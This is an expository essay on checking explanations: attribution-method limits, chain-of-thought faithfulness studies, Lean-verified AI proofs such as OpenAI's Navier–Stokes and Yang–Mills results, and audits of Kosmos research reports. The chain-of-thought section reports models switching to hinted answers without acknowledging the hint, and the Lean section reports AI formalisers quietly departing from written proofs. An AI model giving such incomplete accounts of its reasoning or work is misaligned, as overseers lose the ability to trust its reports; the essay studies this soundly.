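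Σ φⱼ = *p*(*x*) − E[*p*(*X*)].

A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score its own function would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, and many users see this as a reason to trust them.

The theorem makes two assumptions:

1. The input can vary within some range around *x*, and the baseline includes values outside that range. A single training example outside it is enough.
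2. The type of model is flexible enough to behave in any of the ways under consideration near *x*, and to follow simple bent lines or surfaces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this condition.

Now take any two ways in which the model might respond to an input near *x*, such as rising or falling. Suppose that someone has a rule for telling them apart from the attribution scores alone. The rule's sensitivity is its lowest chance of being right over all the models that rise, and its specificity is its lowest chance of being right over all the models that fall. The theorem states that

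specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss has 50% sensitivity and 50% specificity, so it already reaches this limit. No rule based on the scores can guarantee better.

An invented example shows why. Two models predict a patient's chance of recovery from the dose of a drug, and the five doses are equally common in the data:

| Dose | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 50% |
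| Model B | 20% | 50% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 50% |

With only one input, every complete method must give the same score. For a patient on dose 4, that score is 60 − 50 = +10 points in both models. Yet going up to dose 5 raises the predicted chance by 10 points in model A and lowers it by 10 in model B, so a doctor who took the score to mean that a higher dose would help would be wrong about model B. The score compares the patient with everyone in the data, including people on very different doses, so it is a poor guide to the effect of a small change. The proof likewise fixes the model's behaviour near *x* and adjusts the model elsewhere to give the score any chosen value.

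Bilodeau and colleagues mention a published study of cancer trials which concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the trials' survival results. The theorem shows that the Shapley values were not enough to establish this conclusion, though it does not show that the conclusion is false.

Bilodeau and colleagues also found that the scores can be unreliable outside the theorem's worst case, which matters because training may rarely produce models as awkward as model B. In a family of very simple formulas, the sign of the score was wrong for between a quarter and a half of them. In experiments on ordinary trained networks, the scores did little better than chance. The experiments covered only small networks and standard datasets, however, so SHAP may do better on some scientific problems.

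The theorem leaves several options open. Most attribution methods are reliable for linear models. For a small enough change, the gradient (the slope of the model's output at *x*) correctly shows whether the model responds. For larger changes, a researcher can simply run the model many times with different values of the input. Suppose that the researcher wants to know whether an input can change the output by at least ε while it varies over a range δ, and that the output never changes faster than *L* per unit of input. With *n* random tries, the chance of detecting a real effect is at least

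1 − (1 − 2ε / (*L*δ))ⁿ,

and this method never reports an effect that does not exist. If ε is 0.01, δ is 0.05 and *L* is 1, five tries give a chance of 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The number of tries rises steeply when inputs vary together. For ten inputs, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000. That is often affordable on a computer, but the answer is still only about the model.

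### Readable models or post-hoc explanations

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people who make high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. In Oh's account of the argument made by Rudin and others, a post-hoc explanation is a simplified copy of the model. A copy that matched the model perfectly would be just as hard to read, so any readable copy must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, a doctor can't tell whether today's patient is among the other 10%, a problem that readable models avoid.

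A short explanation of a complicated network could be exact if the network turns out to compute something simple. In that case, the doctor could use the short version and discard the network, which is what Rudin recommends. The pneumonia research also supports her, because the readable model there was at least as accurate as the alternatives. It is less clear what a readable model would look like when the inputs are the pixels of a tissue image.

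Oh (2024) defends post-hoc methods by pointing out that scientists have always learned from simplified models that are not strictly true. An explanation of a neural network can be useful in the same way, as long as scientists know roughly where it differs from the network and test what it suggests. Oh calls this "bounded factivity", meaning truth within stated limits. In the diabetes study, for example, the best model relied on nerve structures and two less prominent types of islet cell, not on the insulin-producing beta cells that researchers usually regard as central to the disease. Oh sees this as a challenge to the usual view, though a feature can help predict the disease without playing an important part in it.

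Oh also makes the comparison with human reasoning, citing studies in which the reasons experts reported often differed from what they had attended to. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because an expert's record of good decisions is a reason to trust their next decision but not their account of how they made it. Likewise, a model's accuracy is a reason to trust its predictions, but its explanations need separate evidence.

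The defence is narrower than its title suggests. Oh excludes methods that do no better than random attribution, which would rule out SHAP in most of the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues. Oh also acknowledges relying mainly on one case study and not saying how to measure whether an explanation is close enough to the truth.

Boge and Mosig give a more definite standard. They argue that post-hoc methods can help scientists to understand the world, but only as part of a wider research process in which the resulting explanation makes predictions that could fail. These predictions should also distinguish it from its rivals. To say how well a hypothesis *H* explains a piece of evidence *E*, they use a measure of explanatory power,

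[P(*H* | *E*) − P(*H* | not *E*)] / [P(*H* | *E*) + P(*H* | not *E*)],

which runs from −1 to 1. A good test is one where the hypothesis scores close to 1 and its rival close to −1.

Boge and Mosig apply this standard to a network that classified tissue images as cancerous or healthy. A heatmap suggested the network had found the tumours, but it might have been responding to bright pixels. The researchers stained the tissue to show where the tumours were, and the stain agreed with the heatmap. Suppose the two hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, and the stain had a 90% chance of agreeing if the network had found tumours and a 10% chance if it had found bright pixels. The tumour hypothesis then scores 0.8 and the bright-pixel hypothesis scores −0.8. Boge and Mosig note that scientists learned something about the network from the study, but nothing new about cancer.

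Their best example is a study that Bajorath and colleagues published in 2021, four years before his warning. The study trained random forests to distinguish compounds that act on both proteins in a given pair from compounds that act on only one. For some pairs, Shapley values highlighted a caffeine structure in the compounds. The forests also misclassified almost all of the few compounds that contained this structure but acted on only one protein, which is evidence that they were relying on caffeine and that the explanation was faithful.

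The researchers then searched the literature and found laboratory work on a different set of caffeine compounds that did act on both proteins. Boge and Mosig conclude that the only reasonable explanation left is a real connection between caffeine and this behaviour. Their conclusion is a little strong, since the compounds that the forests misclassified show that caffeine is not always enough. Boge and Mosig suggest a better test, which would compare varied groups of chemicals with and without caffeine.

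Both sides of this dispute accept that post-hoc explanations are imperfect, but they disagree mainly about how people will use them. Rudin is concerned with decisions in which someone acts on an explanation directly, so a mistake in it can harm a patient or a defendant. In the research that Boge and Mosig describe, the explanation only suggests what to test, and an unfaithful one may do no more harm than waste an experiment. Scientists who cannot run an independent test are in much the same position as Rudin's decision-makers, so her argument applies to them too. Experiments are unlikely to settle a further, philosophical disagreement about whether a partly false account can provide understanding.

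### The reasons that language models give

Language models can write explanations of their own answers, and many now produce step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they respond. This reasoning reads like a record of how the model reached its answer, and researchers have tested whether it is one. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes to see whether the answer changed. How much it changed depended heavily on the task.

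In another common test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran the best-known study of this kind in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in that study Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so longer reasoning is not a sign of candour. Newer models have since replaced both.

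Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, each of which pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning acknowledged the answer's dependence on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended little on model size.

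These rates are not directly comparable with Anthropic's, which were much lower. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier result. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed in the meantime.

The choice of judge has a large effect even on identical text. Young also used a two-stage check that first searched the reasoning for telltale phrases and then passed unclear cases to a panel of three language models. The percentage of reasoning that each method counted as acknowledging the hint was:

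| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Two-stage check |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| The question's hidden data contain this answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The grading program expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The gap for the professor's opinion probably reflects the difference between mentioning a hint and admitting its influence. A model might write that a professor favours B, say it will work the problem out independently, and then settle on B. A phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, but a stricter judge may not. Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), reports overall rates of 74.4% for the phrase search alone, 82.6% for the full two-stage check, and 69.7% with Claude Sonnet 4 as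 the judge. A single percentage therefore means little unless the researchers also say what they counted as an acknowledgement.

Hint experiments also have more basic limits. Young ran each question only once without a hint, so some models may have switched answers for reasons other than the hint. And a model that acknowledges a planted hint may still leave out influences that nobody planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes other warning signs, such as a model that gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and changes its reasoning to fit. It finds that models trained to reason at length are generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

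Whether readers learn about the hint also depends on which text they see. Using a rough keyword search, Young found that about 87.5% of the reasoning passages mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning passages and in none of its final answers. Young describes this as suppression, but final answers are often short and leave out most of the reasoning anyway. People who read only the final answer could still have checked it, and since every hint pointed to a wrong answer, a careful check would usually have exposed the mistake.

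## Checking machine-written proofs

A reader has to ask an expert or check physical evidence to find out whether a language model has answered a chemistry question correctly. In mathematics, a computer can do much of the checking by confirming that each line of a proof follows from earlier ones, even if nobody understands the argument as a whole. This makes mathematics the clearest test of whether people can verify an explanation they do not understand. Verifying a proof means establishing that its conclusion follows from its assumptions, while understanding it means grasping why the conclusion is true, well enough to explain the idea to a colleague or use it on another problem.

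The difference began to matter in practice in 2026, when AI systems started producing proofs faster than mathematicians could read them. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 families of results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

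### What Lean checks

Many of these proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Formalisation, the translation of a statement and its proof into such a language, has four parts:

1. The author defines the objects involved, or takes their definitions from Mathlib, a large shared library.
2. The author states the theorem in terms of those definitions.
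3. The author supplies a proof, which a person or an AI system may have found by any method.
4. Lean's kernel, a small program, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and results already proved.

Suppose the theorem is that the sum of two even numbers is even. The author defines a number *a* as even if *a* = 2*k* for some whole number *k*. Given *a* = 2*k* and *b* = 2*m*, the proof supplies *k* + *m*, and the kernel confirms that 2*k* + 2*m* = 2(*k* + *m*). An author can leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry", and the rest of the file will still run, so readers need to check that the main theorem doesn't depend on any such gap. If it doesn't, and the author has added no dubious axioms, a mistake in the logic is very unlikely.

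Suppose the author writes "for some real number *k*" by mistake. Every whole number then counts as even, because 7 = 2 × 3.5. The kernel still accepts the proof, and the theorem keeps its name but is no longer about even numbers. The kernel works only with the definitions it receives, so somebody has to compare them with what the author meant. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* calls this comparison the crucial piece of verification that people still have to do.

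*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a subtler example, paraphrased here. A textbook defines *n* as the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers, and sets *r* = 1/(*n* + 1). No such *n* exists, since every natural number equals itself plus 0, so *r* does not exist either. In Lean, however, the standard function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function gives *n* = 0 and *r* = 1, and Lean will accept a proof that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. Because the textbook's *r* does not exist, the Lean theorem is about something else.

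Mistakes of this kind also happen on a large scale. In spring 2026, Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who looked at the results. One, Jack McCarthy, examined a book for which Meta reported formalising 56% of the target statements, and he could not find one without a fatal error. Meta had checked whether the translations were faithful mainly by asking other AI systems.

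A wrong formal statement can also mislead someone trying to solve a famous problem. In the Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2026), a record of discussions among Lean users, Tomas Skrivan examines a claimed solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The solver had relied on a formal statement from a public collection that Skrivan remembered as mostly AI-generated, and he thought the statement was wrong. If he was right, even a correct Lean proof of that statement would not have solved the problem.

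### The audit of OpenAI's ten results

*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three things that are easy to confuse when a company announces a proof. The formalised proposition is what the Lean code states. The published theorem is what the manuscript states and argues for. The advertised achievement is what people claim for the work, including its novelty and importance. A successful Lean check establishes only the formalised proposition. Someone has to compare the meanings of the two statements to confirm that the check also covers the published theorem, and judging the advertised achievement takes knowledge of the field.

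Their audit concerns ten results that OpenAI announced on 1 August 2026, in subjects ranging from coding theory to quantum information. By OpenAI's account, an internal model found the arguments, people wrote them up with a model's help, and the model then formalised the results in Lean. Each result has its own chapter. Sienicki and Sienicki examined what reviewers had established by late August, in 18 assessments of particular chapters, and did not try to reconstruct all ten proofs. Three chapters had only one assessment.

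No confirmed substantive error in a principal result remains in these assessments. This does not mean that the reviewers verified the proofs, because some checked much more than others. A reviewer of Chapter 1, for instance, recalculated a central constant, ½ log₂(2π/e) ≈ 0.604, and got the same value, but did not claim to have rederived all the surrounding estimates. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore use a separate category, "verification incomplete", for steps that nobody has checked deeply enough to judge.

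One objection turned out to be the reviewers' own mistake. Chapter 6 is about quantum games that people play many times in parallel, and an early audit reported that a condition in one lemma was the wrong way round. In the manuscript, the condition is

(1 / (*n* − |*D*|)) Σ P(*W̅*ᵢ | *W*_D) > δ,

where the sum runs over the rounds *i* outside a set *D*. The symbol *W*ᵢ stands for success in round *i*, and the bar above it means the opposite, so the condition is about the average chance of failure. When software extracted the text from the PDF, it dropped the bar and turned failure into success. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, which may even have had a counterexample. The auditors withdrew it after looking at the typeset page.

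Chapter 8, which proves a conjectured upper limit on the volume of certain convex shapes, has not been fully verified. One of its two assessments recommends minor revision. The other recommends major revision because several steps are too compressed for a reader to check, though it offers no counterexample. OpenAI's repository lists Lean proofs without gaps for all ten principal results, including this one. A mathematician who accepts that the formal statement expresses the result correctly can therefore be confident that the limit holds without knowing whether the written argument for it works.

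Later research provides evidence that does not depend on the reviewers. Chapter 7 is about the closest vector problem, which is to find the point of a regular grid nearest to a given target. OpenAI's theorem implies that even getting within a factor of *n*^(1/400) of the smallest distance is hard, where *n* measures the size of the problem. A later paper by Z. Song raised the factor to nearly *n*^(1/8). For *n* equal to a million, these factors are about 1.04 and 5.6. Any method that got within 1.04 would also get within 5.6, so if the looser task is hard, the tighter one is too. If Song's theorem is correct and uses the same definitions and assumptions, it implies OpenAI's theorem, even if OpenAI's proof has an error.

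Chapter 4, which refutes Connes's rigidity conjecture, has less complete support. The conjecture is that certain infinite groups can be recovered from an algebra built out of them. S. Zhou independently found two different groups with the same algebra, which is enough to refute it. OpenAI's formalised proposition is that an infinite family of such groups exists, and Zhou's work does not confirm that.

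Sienicki and Sienicki are not independent of the record they summarise. They organised the review project, took part in it, and wrote the audit of Chapter 6, whose objection they had to withdraw. They also used generative AI to prepare their article. They disclose all of this, have made the underlying reports public, and say that the 18 documents do not represent 18 independent reviewers. They report no confirmed error, which is encouraging, but they have a stake in the project, and the later theorems are better evidence.

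### The Navier–Stokes proof

The best-known machine-written proof concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's second law of motion to fluids. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. This question was one of the Millennium Prize problems.

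OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can develop a singularity. In the solution, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth external force acts on it. A vortex forms and spirals inward, becoming longer and thinner. It speeds up as it shrinks, but its energy stays finite. The difficulty is that terms in the equations have to grow without limit while cancelling each other precisely enough to keep the force smooth. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof within 88 hours, and another model, GPT-6 Astra, formalised it in 17 more hours.

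OpenAI advertised this as a solution to the Millennium problem. The official description gives a choice of four statements to prove, A to D, and OpenAI's theorem establishes C and D, which allow an external force. A fluid at rest stays at rest if nothing pushes it, so this solution needs the force. The result fits the official wording but leaves open whether a moving fluid could develop a singularity without any force.

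The written proof is 166 pages long. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that few mathematicians think the proof is wrong, because the Lean code compiled as expected, but mathematicians complain that they have learned little from it. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said the paper does not explain which parts are important, which are routine, or how the ideas fit together. He thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting.

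The missing explanation can be quite short. The proof relied heavily on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose strategy Quanta Magazine explains in a few sentences. They build an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution of the equations, and combine them into a solution with a singularity. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but in their earlier results the combined force was not smooth enough for the prize. A reader of this account knows roughly how the method works and which obstacle the new proof had to overcome. The Lean code guarantees that the proof overcame this obstacle, but a mathematician would still want to know how it did so.

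### A different proof in Lean

Mathematicians who set out to learn from the 166 pages could at least assume, it seemed, that Lean had checked the argument they were reading. In October, Bastounis and colleagues showed that it had not. They had already found that a chatbot can produce a valid Lean proof from an invalid written one. In one of their examples, the theorem was that

*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1

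is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a proof based on the false factorisation (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and asked it to write the argument in Lean. ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and the proof compiled. Anyone who took this as a certificate for the original argument would have been mistaken.

They then compared OpenAI's written proof with its Lean code, partly with the help of GPT-6 Astra, and checked two mismatches carefully by hand. One is in a step that undoes a derivative. Let *F* be a smooth function on a torus (a square whose opposite edges join up) whose average is zero, and let *N* be the derivative in a fixed direction. The proof needs a limit on the size of *N*⁻¹*F*, the function with average zero whose derivative in that direction is *F*. If ‖*G*‖ᵣ stands for the largest size that a function *G* or any of its derivatives up to order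 *r* reaches, the two versions are

‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *C* ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₄ (paper)

‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *K* ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₅ (Lean),

where *C* and *K* are constants that may depend on *m*.

The difference comes from how each proof adds up waves. Any such *F* is a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers *k*. Taking *m* derivatives multiplies the size of a wave by at most about |*k*|ᵐ, and undoing *N* can multiply it by about |*k*| again, so *m* + 1 derivatives of *F* are needed to offset this growth. The remaining derivatives have to make the sum over all the waves converge. In two dimensions, the sum of 1/(1 + |*k*|)ˢ converges whenever *s* is greater than 2. The paper uses *s* = 3, for a total of *m* + 4 derivatives, and the Lean proof uses *s* = 4, which gives *m* + 5.

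The Lean estimate is weaker, but *F* is smooth, so the extra derivative always exists. In the other mismatch, the proofs use different methods to show that two solutions of the same problem must be identical. The written proof limits the size of an integral involving the difference between the solutions' pressures, and this limit depends on the size of the difference between their velocities. The limit in Lean also depends on how sharply the velocity difference varies from place to place, and Bastounis and colleagues say that the two limits are hard to compare. For one step, the written proof cites a published theorem, but the Lean proof uses a simpler fact instead. This may be because a Lean proof can't rely on a citation. Everything it uses must also be formalized, so an easier route saves work.

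Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They blame the mismatches on how AI systems formalise proofs. The system uses the written proof as a guide to write a Lean version, then revises that version until Lean accepts it. Success depends only on proving the final theorem, so the system can repair a faulty step or replace a sound one. If the written proof contains an error, the system has to depart from it to succeed.

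OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. This is quite possible, and the theorem would still hold, since one valid proof is enough. But if there are two proofs, Lean has checked the one that almost nobody will read, and the one written in English still needs human referees. For example, a mathematician who wants to use the paper's estimate with *m* + 4 derivatives cannot cite the Lean code for it.

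It is debatable how far OpenAI had claimed otherwise. It describes its repository as containing formalisations of the "results" in the paper. The mismatches do not contradict this description if "results" means the main theorems, but a reader could reasonably take the word to include the lemmas.

### What a worst-case theorem implies for one proof

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system can ever translate every mathematical text faithfully. Their argument uses definitions like the one of the smallest number that is not a sum of two others, which make sense only if the number exists. Suppose that a textbook lists polynomials *p*₀, *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, with whole-number coefficients. For each position *e* in the list, it defines *n*ₑ as the smallest natural number *n* for which

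*p*ₑ(*n*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers *x*₁ to *x*ₖ. If *n*ₑ does not exist, there is nothing to translate, and a faithful translator must say so.

They prove that when *k* is at least 9 and the list contains every such polynomial, no algorithm can decide for every *e* whether *n*ₑ exists. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Earlier work on Hilbert's tenth problem shows how to turn any computer program into a polynomial equation with nine unknowns. The equation has a solution for a given *n* exactly when the program stops on input *n*.
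2. So for the polynomial that encodes a given program, *n*ₑ exists exactly when there is some input on which the program runs for ever.
3. No algorithm can decide this for every program. It would remain impossible even with a device that solved the halting problem, the question of whether a program stops on a given input, which is itself beyond any algorithm.

They can make the task even harder, without limit, by using more complicated definitions. Informally, they say that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem.

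The theorem implies much less about a single proof than this suggests. It concerns a translator that must give the right answer for every definition on an infinite list. A paper contains finitely many definitions, and a careful author has usually shown that the objects exist. A translator can also decline a doubtful case, or write "if *n* exists" into the Lean statement, where a reader will see it. In principle, a paper could contain a definition for which the usual axioms do not settle whether it makes sense. But the theorem gives no reason to expect one in any particular paper, and the mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof had nothing to do with definitions of this kind.

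Bastounis and colleagues found those mismatches by reading equations alongside the corresponding code. They describe this as delicate and very time-consuming, but their theorem doesn't rule it out. The theorem's limit also applies to any person who follows a fixed procedure, so it is not a reason to prefer human translators. It does rule out a program that would certify every translation as faithful, so people cannot fully automate the comparison.

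A formal proof can be too long in practice to compare with a written proof line by line. Bastounis and colleagues mention that Anthropic's recent formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines. Someone who only wants to trust the theorem can read just the formal statement and the definitions it depends on, which usually make up a small part of the code. But a mathematician who wants to learn from the written version needs a comparison of the two whole proofs, which is a much larger task.

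### The withheld Yang–Mills proof

OpenAI initially withheld the written proof of its next major result, which concerned Yang–Mills theory. This theory is a set of equations that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The Millennium problem asks for a proof that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics and has a mass gap, which implies that it predicts no massless particles. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of existence only, not of the mass gap. OpenAI said that its models wrote the proof on 9 September and that the formalisation was complete on 16 October. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, quotes the announcement in his blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop*.

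OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to five physicists led by David Gross and let them decide when to release it. They wanted to be convinced that it was correct first. On 10 November, after checking that the Lean code corresponded to the problem, they said they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they published the code, about a million lines long, but not the written proof, which they said "we do not claim to fully understand". They were therefore vouching for the theorem based on its formal statement and a mechanical check.

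Woit disputes that the formalised proposition supports what OpenAI advertised. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he points out that the official description of the problem excludes proofs of "weak existence" unless they also establish further properties of the theory, such as the mass gap. A weak existence proof starts from a series of approximations and shows that some of them approach a limit, but it may reveal little about that limit. Woit says OpenAI proved only weak existence. According to Mint, the committee thought the model had met the first of the problem's two requirements.

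Woit is a fierce critic of OpenAI, but his quotation from the official description is easy to check. The two sides disagree on how much the proof establishes about the limit. More computer checking would not resolve this, because both can accept that the code is valid. Someone has to compare the formalised proposition with the official problem and decide whether the proposition meets the problem's conditions.

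According to Woit, other groups used AI agents to turn the code into human-readable documents within hours of its release. Bastounis and colleagues had warned about this shortcut a month earlier. A translation from Lean into English can be as unfaithful as one from English into Lean, and it needs the same checks.

The secrecy lasted about a month. A group of mathematicians that OpenAI had set up to advise it was among those who objected, and called for immediate release. By late November the physicists had published the manuscript, which Woit describes in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*. The manuscript also covers quantum chromodynamics, the theory of quarks, and a model that OpenAI had called a "unified completion of the Standard Model". Woit objects that this model lacks a Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs. He says that the assessments of these additional parts are highly incomplete,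 and that those of pure Yang–Mills theory mainly check whether the Lean code agrees with the claims in words. Anyone can now read the written proof, but by Woit's account its argument has had much less scrutiny than its conclusion.

### What mathematicians want besides the truth

Mathematicians had a similar dispute half a century ago. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries have different colours. They supposed that some map needs a fifth colour and considered the smallest one. They showed that it must contain at least one of well over a thousand particular arrangements of countries. For each arrangement, a computer confirmed that any four-colouring of a suitable smaller map would lead to a four-colouring of the original, so a smallest map that needs five colours cannot exist. Checking every case by hand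 was not practical. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in Coq, a system similar to Lean, which left very little room for doubt but still depended on a long list of cases.

William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, discussed the controversy in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. He thought it arose because people wanted to understand the proof as well as know the result, and that it had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true. In his view, the job of mathematicians is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and proving theorems is one way of doing it.

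Thurston supported this with an example from his own career. As a young man he proved theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and other mathematicians soon began to leave the subject. His papers were hard to learn from without the background he had in his head, and people thought he was leaving little for others to prove. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into sharing his way of thinking, and many others took up the subject. The foliation theorems were correct and a human proved them, so mathematicians' complaint about the Navier–Stokes paper can apply to human work too.

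A certified theorem is still useful because mathematicians can build on it and stop looking for a disproof. They also know that a difficult manuscript is worth the effort of reading. Woit himself makes this last point in a comment under his post on the release. He says that an AI-written paper with a Lean-verified proof of something new and important must contain something worthwhile, whereas there is no such assurance for an unverified paper in theoretical physics.

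A certificate does not give people an idea they can use elsewhere. Bastounis and colleagues give the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Mathematicians care about it largely because they expect the techniques in a proof to help with other questions. In a statement on 11 September, twenty-five Fields medallists, including Maynard, similarly described solving problems as a means to conceptual understanding. Edward Witten, who helped write the official Yang–Mills problem, called OpenAI's proof a very important milestone but doubted that it would change how physicists work. A proof of the mass gap could matter more to them, because it might help explain why quarks bind into protons and neutrons.

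The ten results of August suggest that people can sometimes learn from machine-written proofs. Chapter 3 constructs a group that is not sofic, which roughly means that no series of finite structures can approximate it. Sienicki and Sienicki report that F. Fournier-Facio soon used the same criterion to produce a different source of examples, and that G. Kun and A. Thom examined how the construction works and derived more groups from it. Both pieces of work required more than confirming that a file compiles.

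Understanding a certified proof takes further work, and it is not yet clear who will do it. In *A Modest Proposal*, Woit suggests that anyone who obtains a proof with AI agents should explain in detail how they used them, much as experimental scientists describe their apparatus, so that others can learn the method. OpenAI has tried to recruit people to write explanations. In October it announced a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how hard certain problems are for computers. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that the company asked a group including the scientists who proposed the hypothesis to explain the disproof in their own words. The group will get the academic credit for what they write, and OpenAI says it will claim none for its models' discoveries.

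## Checking research reports written by AI

Mathematicians can have Lean check a proof that they do not understand, but no comparable tool exists for empirical reports. An empirical report depends on measurements, computer programs, other papers and judgements about what the results mean. Any of these can be wrong while the others are right, so a reader has to check each one separately.

### Five ways a claim can fail

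One Kosmos run that Mitchener and colleagues describe contains an example of each kind of failure. Researchers had activated certain neurons in mice, which lowered their body temperature, and the cooled mice suffered smaller brain injuries than untreated ones. Activating the same neurons in mice that were kept warm gave no such protection. Kosmos searched measurements of the chemicals in the animals' brains for changes that might explain the benefit of cooling.

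| Where a claim can fail | Example from the mouse study | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A description of the dataset lists six warm mice, but the experiment had five | Compare the dataset with the laboratory's records |
| Code | Kosmos reported a strong correlation between two substances, apparently after mixing up the values for some mice | Redo the analysis with separately written code |
| Citation | Kosmos gave a substance called carnosine a special role in cell membranes that the literature does not support | Read the papers |
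| Inference | Kosmos concluded that the brain was recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA rather than making new ones | Ask what else could produce the result, and whether these data could tell the difference |
| Interpretation | Kosmos described a rise from 30.0% to 31.0% in one type of membrane fat as a way of adapting to cold | Ask an expert how large a change would have to be to matter |

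The wrong number of mice came from the instructions for the experts who checked the report, not from Kosmos. The inference about recycling fails because the measurements show only how much of each chemical was present at one point in time, not how fast the brain was making it. The figure for the membrane fat was 30.6% in the untreated mice, which did not differ significantly from either of the other groups.

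The source links in a Kosmos report make its code and citations easier to check. They are less useful for checking inferences and interpretations, because a reader can confirm every source and still disagree with the reasoning.

### How often Kosmos was right

Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and asked scientists with relevant expertise to mark each as supported or refuted. The raters could not see the code or papers behind a statement. They had to redo the analysis themselves, search the literature, or judge whether an interpretation followed from the rest of the report. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

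| Type of statement | Supported | Total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 | 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 | 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis or interpretation | 11 | 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 | 102 | 79.4% |

The paper calls the raters independent but does not name them. It credits ten of its authors, one of them at Edison Scientific, with evaluating Kosmos's output, but does not say whether they rated these statements.

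Interpretations seem to fail more often than analyses. Raters refuted 8 of the 19 interpretations and 8 of the 55 analyses. If both types were equally reliable, at least 8 of the 16 errors would fall among the interpretations only about 1.7% of the time. This calculation treats the statements as independent, which is doubtful when many come from the same report. The true accuracy of interpretations could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%, because the sample has only 19.

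The raters also judged analyses and interpretations by different standards. They counted an analysis as supported if they could reproduce its central idea. For an interpretation, they had to assume that the results it relied on were correct and judge only whether it was a reasonable inference. The 57.9% figure may therefore overstate how often interpretations are right. If an interpretation depends on one analysis, and the two go wrong independently, the chance that both are right is 0.855 × 0.579, or about 50%.

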